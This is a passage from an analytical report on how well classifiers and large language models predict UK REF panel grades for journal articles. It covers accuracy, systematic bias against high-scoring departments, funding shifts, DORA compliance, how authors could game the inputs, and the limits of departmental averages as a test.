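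### Correlations between predicted and actual results

For the 12 most promising UoAs, the team calculated what each university's articles would earn under the panel's grades and under the predicted grades, both as an average per article and as a total. Seven of these UoAs appear in the table.

| UoA | Correlation of averages | Correlation of totals |
|---|---|---|
| Public Health | 0.91 | 0.995 |
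| Chemistry | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Clinical Medicine | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| Economics and Econometrics | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Physics | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Computer Science and Informatics | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Mathematical Sciences | 0.66 | 0.98 |

As with Harzing's ranking, the totals correlate so well mostly because large submissions have large totals. Mathematical Sciences has the lowest correlation of averages among the 12 UoAs, yet its totals correlate at 0.98. Traag and Waltman found a wider gap for the same field in REF 2014, where citations and panel grades correlated at 0.96 for totals but only 0.39 for proportions. The funder already knows each submission's size and needs the grades to measure quality, so the correlations of averages are the relevant ones.

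Another problem with the correlation of 0.9997 in *Have you read this?* is that the Italian formula replaced only the grades for outputs. Both sides of the comparison used the same panel marks for impact and environment, which made up 35% of the REF 2014 result. For departments' average output grades alone, the correlation was 0.81 in the 18 fields where the formula could grade at least three quarters of the outputs, and 0.63 across all fields.

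Thelwall and colleagues believe their correlations are the highest reported for predicted REF results, but they considered the predictions too inaccurate to use. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) compares an LLM's scores with experts' scores for the statements that departments write about their research environment. The correlations were above 0.7 in 14 of 34 UoAs, but according to the paper, it is doubtful that anyone would consider this close enough to hand the task over to an LLM entirely.

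### How much universities would gain or lose

When the model graded half of the older articles, small submissions gained or lost up to 25% on those articles. The panel would still read the other 69% of journal articles, so the overall shift would be at most 8%. For submissions of more than 250 articles, the shift was up to 6%, or 2% overall. Some large submissions shifted more, such as the largest one in Computer Science, where predictions were less accurate. It shifted by between 2.5% and 6.6% overall in ten runs. Nearly every university also changed rank at least once in the ten runs, even in the most predictable UoAs. Thelwall and colleagues judged these shifts too large to accept.

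Totals for small submissions are less accurate in percentage terms because there are fewer errors to cancel out. If errors are independent and equally likely to help or hurt, the typical percentage error in a total falls with the square root of the number of articles. For example, if a department has equal numbers of 4* and 3* articles, and a model grades three quarters of each correctly and gives the rest the other grade, the typical error in the department's income (one standard deviation) is about 10% with 25 articles, 5% with 100 and 2.6% with 400.

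Active learning, which leaves the model only the easier articles, usually produced smaller shifts. Averaged over ten runs, the largest shift was 3.9% overall for any submission and 1.9% for any of the five largest submissions in a UoA. In the worst single runs, both in Chemistry, these figures were 14% and 2.6%.

The 14% probably comes from a department where the model graded very few articles. On the predicted articles alone, the worst shift was exactly 75% in six of the seven UoAs. That is the difference between the funding weights of a 4* and a 3* article, so one wrong grade in a department with one predicted article would produce it. The team then scaled the 75% down by the proportion of all Chemistry articles that the model would grade, about 19%. The repeated 75% also suggests that the team expressed its shifts as percentages of what an all-4* submission would earn. The shifts would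 be larger as percentages of a department's actual income.

Traag and Waltman estimate that in 2017–18 a university in England received about £10,000 a year for a 4* output and about £2,000 for a 3* output. A department with 200 of each would have received £2.4 million a year. A 2% shift would be worth £48,000 a year if it is a percentage of that income, or £80,000 if it is a percentage of the £4 million the department would have received had all its outputs been 4*. Thelwall and colleagues note that even 1.9% may represent several people's salaries.

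### Why high-scoring departments lose

Suppose two departments submit 100 articles each. The panel gives 4* to 80% of Department A's articles and 40% of Department B's, and 3* to the rest. The model again grades three quarters of the articles at each grade correctly and gives the others the wrong one of the two grades.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| 4* articles, panel | 80 | 40 |
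| 4* articles the model keeps at 4* | 60 | 30 |
| 3* articles the model raises to 4* | 5 | 15 |
| 4* articles, predicted | 65 | 45 |
| Funding units, panel | 85 | 55 |
| Funding units, predicted | 73.75 | 58.75 |
| Change in income | −13% | +7% |

The model is equally accurate for both departments, but A has more 4* articles that the model could grade too low and fewer 3* articles that it could grade too high. If the two departments shared a fixed sum, A would lose 8% of its funding and B would gain 13%, though their ranking would stay the same. For large departments, the predicted share of 4* articles would be close to 25% plus half the true share. Because this relationship is linear, predicted and true shares would correlate almost perfectly despite A's loss.

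Statisticians know this problem from other kinds of counting. Kloos, Karch and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning*, give the example of software that looks for solar panels in satellite images. It correctly classifies 98% of roofs with panels and 97% of roofs without. In a city where 100 of 1,000 houses have panels, it will count 98 + 27 = 125. In a city ten times the size with the same proportion, it will count 1,250 instead of 1,000, so the error is still 25%. In general,

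expected predicted share = αp + (1 − α)(1 − q)

where α is the true share of 4* articles, p is the proportion of them that the model identifies, and q is the proportion of other articles that it correctly leaves out. For given values of p and q, the count is right on average at only one true share, (1 − q) / (2 − p − q). In the two-department example this is 50%, so departments above 50% lose and those below it gain.

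The trial showed the same pattern. When the model graded half of the older articles, the correlation between a department's panel result and its gain from prediction was between −0.5 and −0.85 in all but two (Clinical Medicine and Physics) of the eight UoAs with the most accurate predictions. The tendency was weaker with active learning, and most UoAs had too few universities to rule out chance.

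Part of this correlation would appear even if the model were unbiased. A department that was lucky with its panel will tend to do worse under any second assessment, including one by another panel. If the two sets of results are equally spread out and correlate at r, luck alone produces a correlation of −√((1 − r) / 2) between the first result and the change. For the correlations of averages in the trial, this gives about −0.2 to −0.4. The observed correlations are stronger, so the model probably did narrow the real differences between departments, though by less than the raw correlations suggest.

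Correct national totals don't prevent errors in departments' results. In *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) ranked 73,612 REF articles by citations and gave out exactly as many 4*, 3*, 2* and 1* grades in each UoA as the panel had. Departments with high panel grades still lost out in almost every field. (The abstract names Chemistry as the main exception, but the detailed results point to Physics.) In the sciences, the researchers attribute this to strong departments producing good work more consistently than highly cited work. In the humanities, citation grades were almost random, which pulls every department towards the middle. The team broke ties at random, which may have added to the effect.

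The evidence on size is less consistent. Smaller universities tended to gain from the Wolverhampton predictions, but *Have you read this?* found that larger departments did slightly better under the Italian formula than under the REF 2014 panels.

### Gender, career stage and interdisciplinary work

Thelwall and colleagues also compared the average gain across groups of researchers in the 12 UoAs. When the model graded half of the older articles, they found no systematic advantage for men or women, or for early-career or experienced researchers, but interdisciplinary articles may have gained in Economics and Econometrics.

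With active learning, the largest gender difference in a UoA that met the 85% accuracy threshold was 5% in favour of men on the predicted articles, or 0.4% overall. Early-career researchers lost 4% relative to others in Public Health, or 0.3% overall. These differences are small partly because the model graded so few articles.

The checks are also rather crude. The team guessed gender from the first author's first name, but that author may not have submitted the article. Universities applied the interdisciplinary label inconsistently, so a gain for labelled articles could reflect which universities used the label.

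Grading by citations alone produced slightly different results. Articles with a female first author gained relative to those with a male first author in 26 of 34 UoAs, although the difference was rarely clear in any single UoA. Thelwall and colleagues could not tell whether citations slightly overrate women's articles or panels slightly underrate them. Interdisciplinary work gained substantially in Economics and Econometrics and in Law, but there was no clear pattern overall.

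### Reading half the articles and doubling the result

A funder could save time without any model by having the panel read a random half of each large university's articles and assume that the other half had earned the same grades. The team simulated this ten times in each of five UoAs, mostly for universities with at least 200 articles, and found that a university's funding could realistically rise or fall by 4%.

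The technical summary of the Wolverhampton report concludes that predictions shifted the results less than this for large institutions in the most predictable UoAs. The detailed discussion limits that conclusion to Clinical Medicine and describes sampling as preferable where the model is less accurate.

The comparison also favours the model, because sampling skipped half of the articles while the model replaced only 31%. If the panel read 69% of the articles under both schemes, the sampling error would fall from 4% to 2.7%. Sampling doesn't favour any kind of department on average, so a university that lost in one round would be as likely as any other to gain in the next, whereas a high-scoring department could expect to lose from predictions every time.

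### Comparison with a second panel

Traag and Waltman are more favourable to metrics because they apply a different standard. They ask whether switching to citations would change a university's result more than switching to another panel would. For each university and field in REF 2014, they compared the proportion of outputs graded 4* with the proportion among the 10% most cited in their field and year. Panels differed in how readily they gave 4*, so the researchers used a separate conversion rate for each field.

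In Physics, Clinical Medicine and Public Health, a university's proportion of 4* work typically changed by about three percentage points. Its number of 4* outputs typically changed by 12% in Physics, almost 15% in Clinical Medicine and about 16% in Public Health. These figures look much worse than the Wolverhampton shifts, but Traag and Waltman replaced every grade instead of about a third. They also counted only 4* outputs, which exaggerates the effect on funding. In the example above, Department A's 4* count fell by 19% but its income fell by 13%.

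The 12% change in Physics is similar to what their model gives for a second panel, so they concluded that citations did about as well there. Some universities would still have seen much larger changes. Oxford would have had 22% fewer 4* outputs in Physics, whereas a second panel would have changed its number by between −14% and +9% in the model's low-uncertainty version. Aberystwyth would have had 255% more 4* outputs.

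Physics was also the clearest exception in the Italian double reviews. There, Traag and colleagues found that a university's total based on citations typically differed by 7.9% from its total based on one set of reviewers, but totals from two sets of reviewers differed by 3.7%. These percentages can't be compared with the British ones because the Italian exercise used a different scale, but it measured the disagreement between reviewers that the British study had to assume. Traag and Waltman did not recommend replacing peer review, partly because universities might pursue citations instead of good research.

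### What error a funder could accept

It is reasonable to judge a model's random error against the difference a second panel would make. If replacing the panel would typically change a department's income by 5%, a funder would have little reason to reject a model whose random errors change it by 3%. Nobody has measured how much replacing the panel would change income in the REF, so any limit on a model's random error is a guess for now.

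Systematic error needs a stricter limit, because it affects the same universities in every round. A funder might require that no large group of departments, such as the highest-scoring quarter or the smallest quarter, gains or loses more than 1% on average.

The funder could check during the exercise whether errors cancel out, with little extra reading, because the panel would already have graded many of each university's articles. It could hide some of those grades from the model, predict them and compare the predictions with the panel's grades by group. It should group departments by their results in the previous round, because grouping them by the grades being tested would make high scorers appear to lose out through luck alone.

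If the model failed the check, the funder could correct the totals. The method that Kloos and colleagues describe reverses the formula above:

corrected share = (predicted share − (1 − q)) / (p + q − 1)

For Department A, this gives (0.65 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.80, the true share. But dividing by 0.5 also doubles the random error, from about 4 to 9 percentage points for a department with 100 articles. The correction is still worthwhile for A, whose 4* share was 15 points too low. It would make B's result less accurate on average, because B's share was only 5 points too high.

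The correction also assumes that the model makes the same kinds of errors at every university. A model that uses authors' citation records may miss more 4* articles at a university with few well-known researchers. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) similarly warns that an LLM might favour one department's work because of the department's writing style or preferred theories and methods.

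For small submissions, the simplest remedy is for the panel to read everything, as Thelwall and colleagues suggest. The number of departments this affects depends on how much error is acceptable. With the accuracy assumed in the example, and a model that grades 31% of the articles, a department needs about 210 articles to keep its typical random error below 2%. The 41 universities in Chemistry had an average of 51 suitable articles each from 2014–17, and probably about twice that over the full seven years. With a 2% limit, the panel would therefore have to read everything from most Chemistry departments, even though the model did best in Chemistry.

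## What the predictors learn from, and how researchers might respond

The Wolverhampton models relied on things that tend to accompany good work, such as citations, a large team or a well-known journal, because they had no direct measure of quality. Good articles that lack these signs may get low predictions, and the link between the signs and the panels' grades may weaken once researchers know which signs the models use.

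### What the words in abstracts indicate

In *Terms in journal articles associating with high quality*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) analysed the titles, abstracts and keywords of 122,331 REF 2021 articles to find out which words went with which grades. They compared how often each word or short phrase appeared in 4* articles, 3* articles and the rest. A phrase found in 5% of 4* articles, 2% of 3* articles and 1% of the others would score highly on their test, while one found in 2% of each group would score zero. They then sorted the fifty highest-scoring terms in each UoA into style, methods and topics.

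Many of the strongest terms reflected writing style. High grades were associated with the first person and the present tense ("here we show that"), and low grades with phrases such as "this study was". Thelwall and colleagues' report on the main trial found that "we" appeared in more than 72% of 4* articles but fewer than 44% of those graded 1* or 2*. Given how many articles received each grade, there would be three to four times as many 4* articles as 1* and 2* articles combined among those with "we" in the abstract, and roughly equal numbers among the rest.

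The word "we" in an abstract is associated with high grades, probably because some prestigious journals expect it. It appeared in 61% of all REF abstracts, but in 99% of abstracts in *Nature*, 96% in *Science* and 94% in *The Lancet*. Mentions of funding were also associated with high grades in medicine, mainly because *The Lancet* and its sister journals print funding details in the abstract. A model that uses these words is therefore largely identifying the journal.

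An earlier experiment, reported in *Can the quality of published academic journal articles be assessed with machine learning?* (Thelwall, 2022), had similar results. Thelwall had no REF grades, so he trained models to predict whether an article's journal was in the top, middle or bottom third of its field by citations. The models did better than guessing in all 326 fields, but partly by picking up journals' writing styles and topics. Their predictions also shifted average scores substantially between countries and between institutions.

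Before the REF trial, the team added rules to remove more of the publishers' standard wording from abstracts. The REF models also had better inputs and, in some cases, more training data. Even so, Thelwall and colleagues found panel grades much harder to predict than journal thirds, which suggests that software can predict how highly cited a journal is more easily than how a panel graded an article.

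Some method terms are better evidence of quality. In medicine, high grades were associated with "randomly assigned", "double-blind" and other terms from randomised trials. Random assignment protects against some kinds of bias, so the phrase is a reasonable sign of rigour, although it can also appear in articles about badly run trials.

Terms such as "interviews", "thematic" and "qualitative" were associated with low grades in several UoAs, as was research on students and higher education. Thelwall and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the low grades of qualitative research: its authors may be less competent on average, world-leading results may be harder to achieve with these methods, or panels may undervalue it. These terms also may not represent qualitative research well, since expert qualitative researchers may name a more specific method. Whatever the reason, a model trained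 on these grades would tend to predict lower grades for interview studies and would reproduce any prejudice the panel had against them.

Topics raise a similar problem. The terms "warming", "climate" and "ocean" were associated with high grades in Earth Systems and Environmental Sciences, perhaps because these subjects are important or because strong departments happen to study them. If a model learned which topics the best groups favour, its predictions would be what Thelwall and colleagues call "accurate but undesirable". None of the top terms in any field named an aspect of quality, such as novelty or rigour.

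The relationship between article length and quality grade varies by field. In Clinical Medicine, five-page articles were the most likely to get 4*, apparently because some prestigious journals set short limits and put the details in supplementary files. In Public Health, longer articles tended to do better. Thelwall and colleagues also warn that using page and author counts could penalise disabled academics, such as a visually impaired researcher who writes shorter articles or someone with communication difficulties who prefers to work alone, though they note that human panels may do the same.

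### A flaw that the inputs don't record

Suppose a chemistry article reports a catalyst that uses sunlight to turn carbon dioxide into methanol. It has twelve authors from three countries, it appears in a leading journal, its abstract begins "Here we show", and other chemists cite it heavily. But the methanol may have come from carbon contamination on the catalyst. The team should have ruled this out by repeating the experiment with carbon dioxide containing carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon, and checking that the carbon-13 ended up in the methanol, but they didn't.

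An expert in the field would look for that test and might give the article 2*. The model would probably predict 4*, because its inputs don't show whether the test was done. If many chemistry abstracts mentioned carbon-13, the model might learn that the term is associated with high grades. But a term for a check that matters for one kind of experiment would rarely be among the 990 text inputs. Citations may not help either, because chemists who criticise the experiment in their own articles will cite it too.

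The abstract also calls the catalyst the first of its kind. A reader has to know about earlier catalysts to judge that claim. The model's input includes the claim but not the earlier articles, so its prediction would be the same if a little-known group had published the same catalyst eight years before.

The team's full-text test added only counts of words, characters, figures and tables, which slightly lowered accuracy, so it did not show whether giving the model the whole article would solve this problem. CORE, a repository of open-access papers, supplied the texts for 59,194 submitted articles, but only 36,790 matched the main dataset.

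Many of the files had line numbers or copyright notices mixed into the text, and some contained supplementary material or an editor's acceptance letter instead of the article. Cleaner files might not have helped much, since the correlation between the number of figures and the grade was below 0.05 in almost every UoA. The team also found no link between grades and data-sharing statements or appendices, and none of these inputs would have shown that the carbon-13 test was missing.

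### How well a journal stands in for its articles

*Judging a book by its cover* (2023) reports that rumours of panels consulting lists of "4* journals" have circulated for years. Such a list would have been a poor guide to the grades in 2021. Thelwall and colleagues found that two articles from the same journal had the same grade 48.7% of the time. Two articles drawn at random from the whole exercise would match about 39% of the time, so sharing a journal adds only about ten percentage points, and some of that probably reflects differences between fields.

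The agreement was highest in Economics and Econometrics, at 67%, and lowest in the arts and humanities. Only ten journals with more than 10 submitted articles had the same grade for all of them (4* for six journals and 3* for four). No journal with more than 50 submitted articles had more than 90% of them on one grade.

Journal citation rates show a similar pattern. *In which fields do higher impact journals publish higher quality articles?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compared them with the grades of 96,031 articles. The correlation was positive in all 34 UoAs but never above 0.5, and it tended to be highest in health and the life sciences. In Economics and Econometrics it was about 0.5, down from 0.67 in the REF 2014 analysis. It was very low in most of the arts and humanities, with History as an unexpected exception. The researchers suggest that in fields with weak correlations,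 scholars may choose a journal more for its speciality than for its prestige.

These correlations may understate the link across all published research. Universities choose their best work for the REF, which leaves out many weak articles in little-cited journals.

Thelwall and colleagues conclude that a journal's citation rate is never an accurate substitute for judging an article. They still think assessors may reasonably consider it when they lack the time or expertise to judge each article, or when they need only a total for a large set of articles. The case for this is strongest in a broad UoA where no panel member knows a topic as well as the journal's editors and reviewers did. Their decision to publish is then useful evidence, though it doesn't show whether the article was among the best or the worst they accepted.

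### What DORA forbids

The *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (DORA), which grew out of a meeting of journal editors and publishers in December 2012, is stricter. Its first recommendation is not to use journal-based metrics as a substitute for the quality of an article, to assess an individual scientist, or in decisions about hiring, promotion or funding. It argues, among other reasons, that citations are very unevenly spread within a journal and that editors can manipulate the impact factor through their policies.

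A formula that graded articles by impact factor alone would clearly break DORA's rule on journal metrics. The Wolverhampton team argues that DORA doesn't explicitly rule out these metrics as one input among many. This reading is generous, because one of DORA's stated themes is "the need to eliminate the use of journal-based metrics" when considering funding, and REF grades determine funding. However, some of DORA's advice to funders concerns individual grant applicants, which leaves a little room to argue that it doesn't apply to block grants.

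DORA encourages publishers to provide metrics for individual articles, so a panel can consult an article's citation count without breaking its rule on journal metrics. The team therefore calls its smallest set of inputs, the nine indicators without journal data, fully compliant. But DORA also asks people on funding committees to base their assessments on scientific content rather than publication metrics, and none of the nine indicators describes an article's scientific content. Using them to break a tie between two readers would be easier to defend than using them to set a grade.

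Deleting the journal inputs also doesn't fully remove the journal's influence, because the words in abstracts partly identify the journal. The team therefore saw no point in dropping the journal's citation rate to comply with DORA while keeping the text. A funder that wanted to comply strictly would have to drop both, which would reduce accuracy somewhat in most fields, though not in Chemistry or Physics.

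### How authors and universities could raise predicted grades

Once the inputs are public, authors can try to raise their predicted grades by choosing a much-cited topic, aiming for a prestigious journal, adding colleagues from other countries and copying the favoured wording. Panel members in the team's focus groups expected universities to exploit any input they could control. They mentioned self-citation, unnecessary invitations to international co-authors, and a preference for submitting articles with very long author lists, which they said already happens. The team adds gift authorship (naming someone who did not earn it) and citation cartels, whose members agree to cite one another. Authors who know that software will process their text can also write parts of it to influence the result.

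The team left out some inputs for this reason. One was the number of people who had saved an article in Mendeley, a reference manager. This number correlated well with REF 2014 grades, but a university could legitimately encourage its staff to join Mendeley and share each other's articles there.

Thelwall and colleagues expect only mild incentives if the model grades few articles. With active learning, it would have graded about 19% of all journal articles in Chemistry. Raising a predicted grade from 3* to 4* would then earn an average of 0.75 × 0.19, or about 0.14 funding units, if every article were equally likely to go to the model. But the model grades the articles with the most confident predictions, and the features that raise a predicted grade, such as many citations and a leading journal, can also make a 4* prediction more confident. An author who added them might therefore make a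 panel member less likely to read the article.

Retraining the model in each exercise gives some protection. If half of all authors switched to "here we show" and the panel gave them no credit for it, the phrase would distinguish 4* articles from the rest less well, and the new model would give it less weight. This works only when many people use the same trick. A few authors who copied the style would hardly affect the training data, so they would keep their advantage. Retraining also can't recover the research that someone gave up to work on a more cited topic.

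Some focus group members thought that even advisory predictions would change behaviour, because universities respond to the slightest signals. They also feared that using journal information as a model input would discourage people from publishing innovative work in new journals.

No REF has used predicted grades, and the team did not study gaming, so the nearest evidence comes from journal rankings. Thelwall and colleagues cite research showing that rankings have become targets for academics, and that a focus on journal impact can push people away from their preferred topics and from locally relevant work. They also cite an analysis of REF 2014 linking journal ratings to the marginalisation of heterodox economics (schools of thought outside the mainstream). Researchers would therefore probably respond to a published list of inputs. But publishing in a highly ranked journal can also help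 someone's career, so this research doesn't show how much a national funding formula would add to that incentive.

Italy would be a closer comparison because its formula used citations and journal impact directly. An expert group recommended that Italy stop using journal impact factors, citing poor transparency and a method of adjusting for field that did not suit the country. This recommendation is not evidence that Italian researchers gamed the formula.

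### Whether panels respond to the same signs

Defenders of prediction can reply that human panels already reward many of these signs. If so, a model would do little to change authors' incentives. The best support comes from a regression cited by Thelwall and colleagues, in which journal impact factors accounted for up to 89% of the variation in universities' REF results in economics. Some panel members may have disregarded the instruction to ignore journals, or been influenced by journal prestige without realising it.

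The same pattern would appear if good journals selected good articles and panels then judged each one fairly. The 89% figure is also for whole universities, where differences between articles average out. The range of grades within large journals shows that panels were not simply copying a journal list, but it doesn't show that they identified the better articles. The same ambiguity applies to LLMs, since *Journal Quality Factors from ChatGPT More meaningful than Impact Factors* reports that ChatGPT's average scores for journals mostly correlate strongly with national journal rankings.

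An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing an article's quality and its outward signs independently. Researchers would collect 150 unpublished manuscripts, with their authors' consent, and make four versions of each. Two would be sound and two would contain a serious flaw in the method. One of each pair would carry the name of a prestigious journal, a famous university and the favoured wording, and the other would have a little-known journal and university and plainer wording. Each version would go to a different expert, for 600 readings in total. The model would grade the same versions, with the same citation count for all four. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

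| Version | Experts' average grade | Model's average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, plain | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Sound, prestigious | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Flawed, plain | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Flawed, prestigious | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Here the flaw lowers the experts' grades by 0.7 but doesn't change the model's. The signs of prestige raise the experts' grades by 0.2 and the model's by 0.6. If grades varied about as much as they did in Main Panel B, 600 readings would be enough to estimate each effect on the experts' grades to within about a tenth of a grade.

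With results like these, replacing panel members with the model would give authors much more reason to pursue prestige and much less reason to get the method right. If the experts' grades followed the model's pattern instead, the defenders' reply would be correct, and the panels would have a serious problem too. The experts would have to know that some manuscripts contained planted flaws, so they would probably read more suspiciously than a panel member with hundreds of articles to grade, and the experiment would tend to overstate how often a real panel catches a mistake.

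## Whether large language models grade better

The Wolverhampton team had too few graded articles to build a model for Classics, and its models for most of the other humanities did little better than guessing. An LLM needs neither graded articles nor citations, so it might work in fields where those models failed. In tests published up to September 2026, LLMs ranked articles moderately well in many fields but were poor at giving the right grade. Most of these tests also used a substitute for the panels' secret grades, which can make a model look much better than it is.

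### From an instruction to a grade

Much of this research comes from Thelwall, now at the University of Sheffield, and co-authors. Their studies use a similar procedure. They turn REF 2021's guidance for panel members into instructions for the LLM, including the definitions of originality, significance and rigour and of each star level. They then submit one article, usually just its title and abstract, with a request such as "Score this article". The LLM writes a report of several paragraphs, and a program extracts the score.

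The researchers repeat the request between five and 30 times for each article and average the scores. Repetition helps because an LLM generates text partly at random, so the same request may produce 3* once and 4* the next time. Suppose an LLM gives one article 4* in 30% of runs and another in 5%, and otherwise gives both 3*. A single run will usually give both articles 3*, but over many runs their averages will approach 3.30 and 3.05. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and explicit research quality score probabilities from ChatGPT*, likewise suggest that averaging works by drawing on the model's internal probabilities.

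The benefit of averaging scores from several runs depends on the model. In *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, the average of five runs correlated better with human grades than a single run did in all 16 comparisons. But Thelwall (2025), in *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?*, found that averaging improved correlations by 2% at most for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Averaging made little difference because the model gave 95.7% of articles the same score in all five runs.

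Averaged scores tend to bunch around 3, so researchers mostly use them to rank articles. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, point out that a score of 3.05 is almost useless until it is compared with the scores of other articles. Turning the ranking into grades means choosing boundaries. If a panel gives 4* to 38% of its articles, for example, the top 38% of the ranking could get 4*. Nobody knows that percentage until the panel has graded a good sample, so an LLM can rank articles without panel grades but needs some to grade well.

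Researchers had ChatGPT score 822 business and management papers from 11 universities' REF 2021 submissions. They set the boundaries between grades at 49%, 59% and 69%, which brought the results into line with the published ones. Because they chose the boundaries to produce this agreement, it isn't evidence of accuracy. The boundaries would need testing on other universities' papers.

Even a fairly good ranking produces many wrong grades. Suppose half of a set of articles deserve 4* and half deserve 3*, and an LLM's scores correlate at 0.5 with the articles' true quality. If scores and quality both follow a bell curve, giving 4* to the top half of the ranking and 3* to the rest would grade two thirds of the articles correctly, compared with half for guessing. With a correlation of 0.3, it would grade 60% correctly.

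### The first tests

In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research quality?*, Thelwall (2024) tested ChatGPT-4 on 51 of his own articles, including some that journals had rejected or that he had never submitted, so that the set covered the full range of quality. He graded them all himself, then uploaded each one 15 times. Two thirds of ChatGPT's scores were exactly 3*, only 2.5% were lower, and none was 1*. The scores differed from Thelwall's grades by 0.8 of a grade on average.

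The correlation with Thelwall's grades was 0.28 for single runs and 0.51 for the averages. Among the 34 articles he had graded 2.5* or higher, however, the averages correlated at only 0.20, which could be due to chance. The lower figure is more relevant to the REF, because universities submit few weak articles to it. His follow-up on 51 papers, *Evaluating research quality with large language models*, got the best results from titles and abstracts alone, with a correlation of 0.67 after 30 runs.

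Thelwall also took a rejected article that he would have graded 1.5* and changed two words throughout, so that it compared surgery research by humans and squirrels. ChatGPT gave it 4* and praised its rigorous methodology. When he asked separately whether squirrels could write journal articles, ChatGPT answered that they could not. This is only one case, but it suggests that ChatGPT based the score on the article's claims without checking them against other information it could supply.

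*In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024) reports the first test across all subjects. ChatGPT 4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of ChatGPT 4o, scored up to 200 articles from each of the 34 UoAs, 30 times each. The correlation between its scores and REF results ranged from 0.08 in Philosophy to 0.78 in Psychology, Psychiatry and Neuroscience, except in Clinical Medicine, where it was −0.12. The negative correlation is odd because the Wolverhampton classifiers had their highest correlation in Clinical Medicine. It persisted when the researchers repeated the test with a partly different sample.

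### The trouble with departmental averages

Thelwall and Yaghi compared ChatGPT's score for each article with the average grade of all the articles from its department, because the team had deleted the grades of individual articles in 2022. Most later studies have also used department averages. If 90% of a department's articles were graded 4* and 10% were graded 3*, each of its articles counts as 3.9.

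This works to some extent because strong departments have more 4* articles. But a model can also score well by identifying the department. Suppose Department A has 70 articles at 4* and 30 at 3*, and Department B has 30 at 4* and 70 at 3*. Their averages are 3.7 and 3.3. The table shows how four imaginary graders would do.

| Grader | Correlation with the articles' real grades | Correlation with departmental averages |
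|---|---|---|
| Always gives the right grade | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Gives the right grade three times in four | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Identifies the department every time, and gives 4* to A and 3* to B | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Does the same, but identifies the department seven times in ten | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The last grader does as well on this test as a perfect one, although it has no information about the merits of any particular article and gets 42% of the grades wrong.

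An LLM can behave like this without being given the name of the department. Strong departments may favour certain topics, methods and journals, and the words in an abstract partly identify the journal. If Department A publishes more often in *The Lancet* than Department B, a model that gives higher scores to abstracts in that journal's style will tend to rank A's articles above B's. Its scores will correlate with the departmental averages even if they don't separate A's good articles from its weak ones.

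Thelwall and Yaghi estimated the highest correlation that a perfect grader could reach in each UoA (0.40 in the example) by drawing grades at random from each department's published profile and correlating them with the departmental averages. In many health and science fields, ChatGPT's correlation was close to this estimated maximum, and in three UoAs it was higher, though chance could explain the difference. Thelwall and Yaghi find it implausible that ChatGPT ranked articles almost perfectly from their abstracts, as these results would imply if taken at face value. They suggest that strong departments may be better at making a case for their work in abstracts.

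Their sample also made the departments easy to tell apart, because in each UoA they took articles from the top and bottom of the table, where the departments' averages differed by about one grade. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* used random samples of 500 articles from each of six health and life science UoAs. The best model's correlation in Psychology, Psychiatry and Neuroscience was 0.54, well below the earlier 0.78. In Clinical Medicine the best correlation was 0.17, so the earlier negative result may have come from the choice of departments.

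Another worry is that the LLMs' training data may include the REF's departmental results, which were published in 2022. To use them, a model would have to connect an abstract with the university that submitted it. Langfeldt and colleagues cite evidence that LLMs hold little information about who wrote individual articles or where they appeared, which makes this less likely. A model may still have learned from later praise of a famous article. It may also underrate an old article's novelty, because ideas that were new in 2014 are now familiar.

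### Larger samples and more models

In the August 2025 study, Thelwall ran Gemma 3 27B five times on each of 104,187 REF articles. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.239 with departmental averages, compared with 0.252 for ChatGPT 4o-mini and 0.285 for ChatGPT 4o. Gemma is small enough to run on a university's own computers, and it did nearly as well as the commercial models.

These correlations look low partly because the test lowers them. If a perfect grader would score 0.40, as in the example, and the model's errors are unrelated to departments, a correlation of 0.285 implies a correlation of about 0.71 (0.285 / 0.40) with the real grades. That would be better than any Wolverhampton classifier. But if the model partly recognises departments, the true figure could be far lower, and we can't tell from these data whether it does.

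Gemma's correlation was positive in all 34 UoAs and clearly different from zero in 30. The other four each had 426 articles or fewer. Art and Design is among the 30, although the Wolverhampton model's correlation there was only 0.03. This is the best evidence that LLMs can work where classifiers fail. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because the classifiers had to match the real grades.

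LLMs also have an advantage for new articles because these have few citations. Thelwall (2025), in *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align better than citations*, found that ChatGPT 4o's scores correlated better with departmental averages than short-term citation rates did in 26 of the 34 UoAs. Scores from ChatGPT-5 mini, a more recent small model, correlated even more strongly overall.

The study of small and reasoning models, posted in October 2025, tested several ways of improving the scores. Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering, had no clear advantage over other models of similar size and took about five to ten times as long. The researchers suggest this is because an abstract contains too little to reason about. Size made little difference above a certain point. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) worked in all six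 fields, but the one-billion-parameter version seemed too small.

They also included four graded articles in the prompt as examples, one at each star level. This improved the correlation with departmental averages in nine of ten comparisons, but in only six of ten with a second set of human grades. They changed the examples from run to run, and suspect that this variety may have helped more than the examples themselves. Some models misread the prompt, and Llama 4 Scout sometimes graded the four examples as well as the article.

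The second set of grades came from Thelwall, who graded all 2,780 articles himself. The best model in each field had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.51 with his grades. These grades avoid the problem with departmental averages, but Thelwall is not an expert in any of the six fields. A non-expert may give weight to the same features of a medical article as an LLM does, such as a large sample or a confident claim of importance, so the two could agree without either being a good judge.

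### Tests on individual grades

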